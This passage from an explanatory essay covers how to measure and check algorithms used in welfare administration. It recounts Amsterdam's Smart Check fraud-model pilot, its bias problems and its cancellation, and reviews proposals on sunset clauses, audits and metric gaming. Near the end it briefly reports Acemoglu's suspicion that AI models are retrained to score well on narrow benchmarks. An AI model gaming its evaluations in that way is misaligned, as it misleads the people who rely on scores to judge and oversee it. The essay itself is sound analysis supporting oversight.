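Some of the 1,656 people would have claimed without any adviser. To find out how many, the city can invite 5,000 randomly chosen people to use the adviser now and the other 5,000 six months later. Suppose that in those six months 1,100 people in the first group get a benefit, 828 of them through the adviser, and 600 people in the second group get one. The adviser is then responsible for about 500 extra payments. The other 328 people it seems to have helped would have been paid anyway.

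The effect is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5. A trial of the same size could easily miss the difference between 92% and 98% accuracy, which is worth at most 1.1 points. It would probably detect the effect of raising applications from 50% to 60%, worth up to 3.3 points, so it makes sense to test the simpler form first.

Random invitations don't suit a system that might do serious harm. Its owners can first run it in the background, where its outputs affect nobody, then try it on a limited number of real cases, and expand its use only if it passes both tests.

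Before the launch, the city should also write down when it will stop trusting each measure. Manheim recommends setting a fixed review date and listing events that would trigger an earlier review. Gasser and colleagues propose a *sunset clause*, under which a measure lapses unless someone shows that it still works. They suggest watching for scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and gains on a test that don't appear in real outcomes. The city might, for example, drop applications as a measure if they rise for two quarters while the phone survey results stay flat.

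Some measures, such as the ranking of models on ImageNet, stay informative for a long time. Gasser and colleagues therefore go too far when they base the sunset clause on the view that all metrics decay under enough pressure. But a sunset clause doesn't require that view to be true, because a measure that still works can pass the review. When a measure is replaced, nobody can compare this year's figures with last year's, though running the old and new measures side by side for a few months reduces the problem.

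### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of this advice and still failed. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the person's home. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds no evidence of wrongdoing. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it did investigate, avoid bias, and do better than its caseworkers. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

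The city disclosed the code and ran reporters' tests on its own data, which led to two accounts, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Both describe extensive safeguards. The model was of a type whose reasoning people can inspect. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists privacy and human rights assessments, and training to stop staff trusting the model too much. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision.

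The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so each training label was an official's judgement, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
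|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last shows a bias against Dutch ones, the same kind of conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data. Past cases that had needed investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. Cases that had not needed investigation were weighted the opposite way. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.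 But full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened.

In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. It led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

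The failure arose partly because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that need investigation and 30% of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications need it, the model flags 500, of which 350 (70%) are correct. If only 70 need it, the model flags 328, of which 49 (15%) are correct. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was too low, which the city could have corrected. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

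Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, for example, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The two accounts also disagree about whether the city could make the most important comparison, between the model and human reviewers. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no direct comparison was possible.

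The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

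### What the safeguards could catch

The pilot worked as a test because it exposed the model's faults within months, and the city acted on them. By contrast, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. The scandal involved a risk-scoring algorithm for childcare benefits and led the government to resign in 2021. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) lists systems that ended only after people went to court, including a Dutch tool for detecting welfare fraud (SyRI) and a formula Idaho used to set care budgets for people with disabilities.

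However, nearly all the safeguards checked whether the model was accurate and fair, and hardly any addressed whether the city should be building it. The Participation Council, 15 people who included benefit recipients and their advocates, did raise that question. The city first presented the plan to them in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the design. The council did persuade the city to leave out age and use fewer facts about each applicant, but its final request was to end the experiment.

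The city's measure of success was weak too. It wanted to reject a larger share of the people it investigated, but its own staff decided whom to reject. If they took a flag as a sign of guilt, they would reject more people and the model would look better. Staff were trained not to overtrust the model, but the rejection rate can't show whether the training worked. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate, although the pilot didn't support this.

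Amsterdam's experience is therefore better evidence for testing in stages than for the belief that careful design produces a fair system. A clean result on old applications was not enough, and the city learned this before a full rollout because it had planned a small live test. It might have saved most of the money by settling the council's objection first.

### The caseworkers' own bias

When the city ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers. It had tested them too, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that returning to this process was also a decision. The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several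 times by June 2025.

The objection is serious because discretion can be worse than a flawed formula, which at least applies the same rule to everyone. In 1984 the Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, because a neighbour who worked there had secretly recorded a male friend's visits. She had to go to court to get the benefits back.

The objection shows that the caseworkers need the same tests as the model, but not that Amsterdam should have kept Smart Check, which in the pilot was about as biased as the caseworkers and no better at the job. To test the caseworkers, the city could have a second person re-examine a random sample of their decisions each quarter, including applications they let through, since checking only the flagged ones wouldn't reveal missed cases.

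Some critics think no test would be enough. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and wants agencies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions. Better measurement can't settle this disagreement, because Amnesty's objection would still apply to an accurate model.

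Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, would have started from a different need. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it, the problem the invented adviser addresses. Systems meant to help people can also go wrong. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits office has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found by the algorithm. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that national auditors found serious flaws. Colleagues who investigate fraud could read the advisers' notes on what parents had told them. The number of parents who accept help doesn't show whether they ended up with less debt, and parents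 who learn about the notes may stop accepting.

### Proposals for choosing and checking measures

Thomas and Uminsky recommend that organisations use several measures without reducing them to a single score, combine them with people's own accounts, and involve those most affected from the beginning. They cite Clifford Chance, a law firm that stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and client service. People's accounts can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. For example, an interviewer might learn that people abandon the welfare form because it requires a letter they lost when they moved. None of the four rates would show this. Amsterdam did much of what Thomas and Uminsky recommend, though the people it consulted could change the model's design but not its purpose.

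Outside audits are a further protection because the owner of a system has reasons not to examine it closely. Thomas and Uminsky draw on Slee's argument that companies have incentives to set the wrong rules for their own algorithms. Smart Check shows that audits are possible even when the records are private. Reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them and shared only totals. The tests found the bias against parents, which the city said it hadn't looked for. But the arrangement depends on trust, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

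*The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) argues for a standardized, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. A common standard would make systems easier to compare, but it would also give every developer the same target, so it would need its own audit measures.

Manheim focuses more on how people will respond to a measure. He recommends *pre-gaming*, or imagining how someone would exploit a measure before adopting it. A supplier paid for each application might push hopeless ones, and a supplier paid for each approval might turn away difficult cases. One remedy is to pay for meeting a fixed standard instead of for the highest possible score. But a limit can become a target too. Airlines that had to log their crews' hours began scheduling them close to the legal maximum.

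Manheim also considers keeping a measure secret or choosing it afterwards. Both make gaming harder, but choosing afterwards gives officials discretion that people distrust. He suggests a compromise in which everyone knows the list of possible measures in advance and an uninvolved party later decides which ones count. This might suit a supplier's contract, but it would be harder to defend for decisions about claimants, who are entitled to know the rules.

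Acemoglu suspects that companies distort general AI models by retraining them to score well on one narrow measure after another, though he admits that nobody can know for sure. He prefers systems confined to clearly defined areas, such as legal work, with simpler measures that are harder to game. A narrow task makes a system easier to check and limits what it can do to raise its score, but it doesn't guarantee a good measure. Smart Check had one task and 15 inputs, and still learned from a doubtful label. Simple measures may also leave out more. Accuracy, the simplest measure of the welfare adviser, misses most of the people who go without a payment.

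Gasser and colleagues focus on whether the people in charge can notice that a measure has stopped working. They want oversight to be a form of inquiry in which engineers, independent researchers and affected people regularly ask whom a system is harming and what would count as evidence of failure. Before replacing a failed benchmark, they would investigate why it had seemed adequate. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, and bodies whose main job is to check the measures rather than the AI systems.

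They see rules for medical devices as a start. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a plan that states how an AI-enabled device may change after release and how each change will be tested. But they cite a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that the monitoring of AI systems after release is still underdeveloped. They also concede that existing institutions can't yet carry out the proposal.

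Their proposal fits Amsterdam's problem best because it lets people question the goal as well as the score, but it can also most easily turn into endless discussion. An inquiry with no fixed standard can excuse a failing system as easily as expose one, especially if the agency that bought the system runs the inquiry. Setting numerical criteria in advance protects against that. Amsterdam had said before the pilot that Smart Check should lead to fewer investigations, so when investigations increased, nobody could present the result as a success.

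All of this costs money, and Manheim advises matching the effort to the stakes. A chatbot that gives a library's opening hours doesn't need a randomized trial, but most of the seven steps can be justified for a system that helps decide who gets investigated or who gets money to live on.
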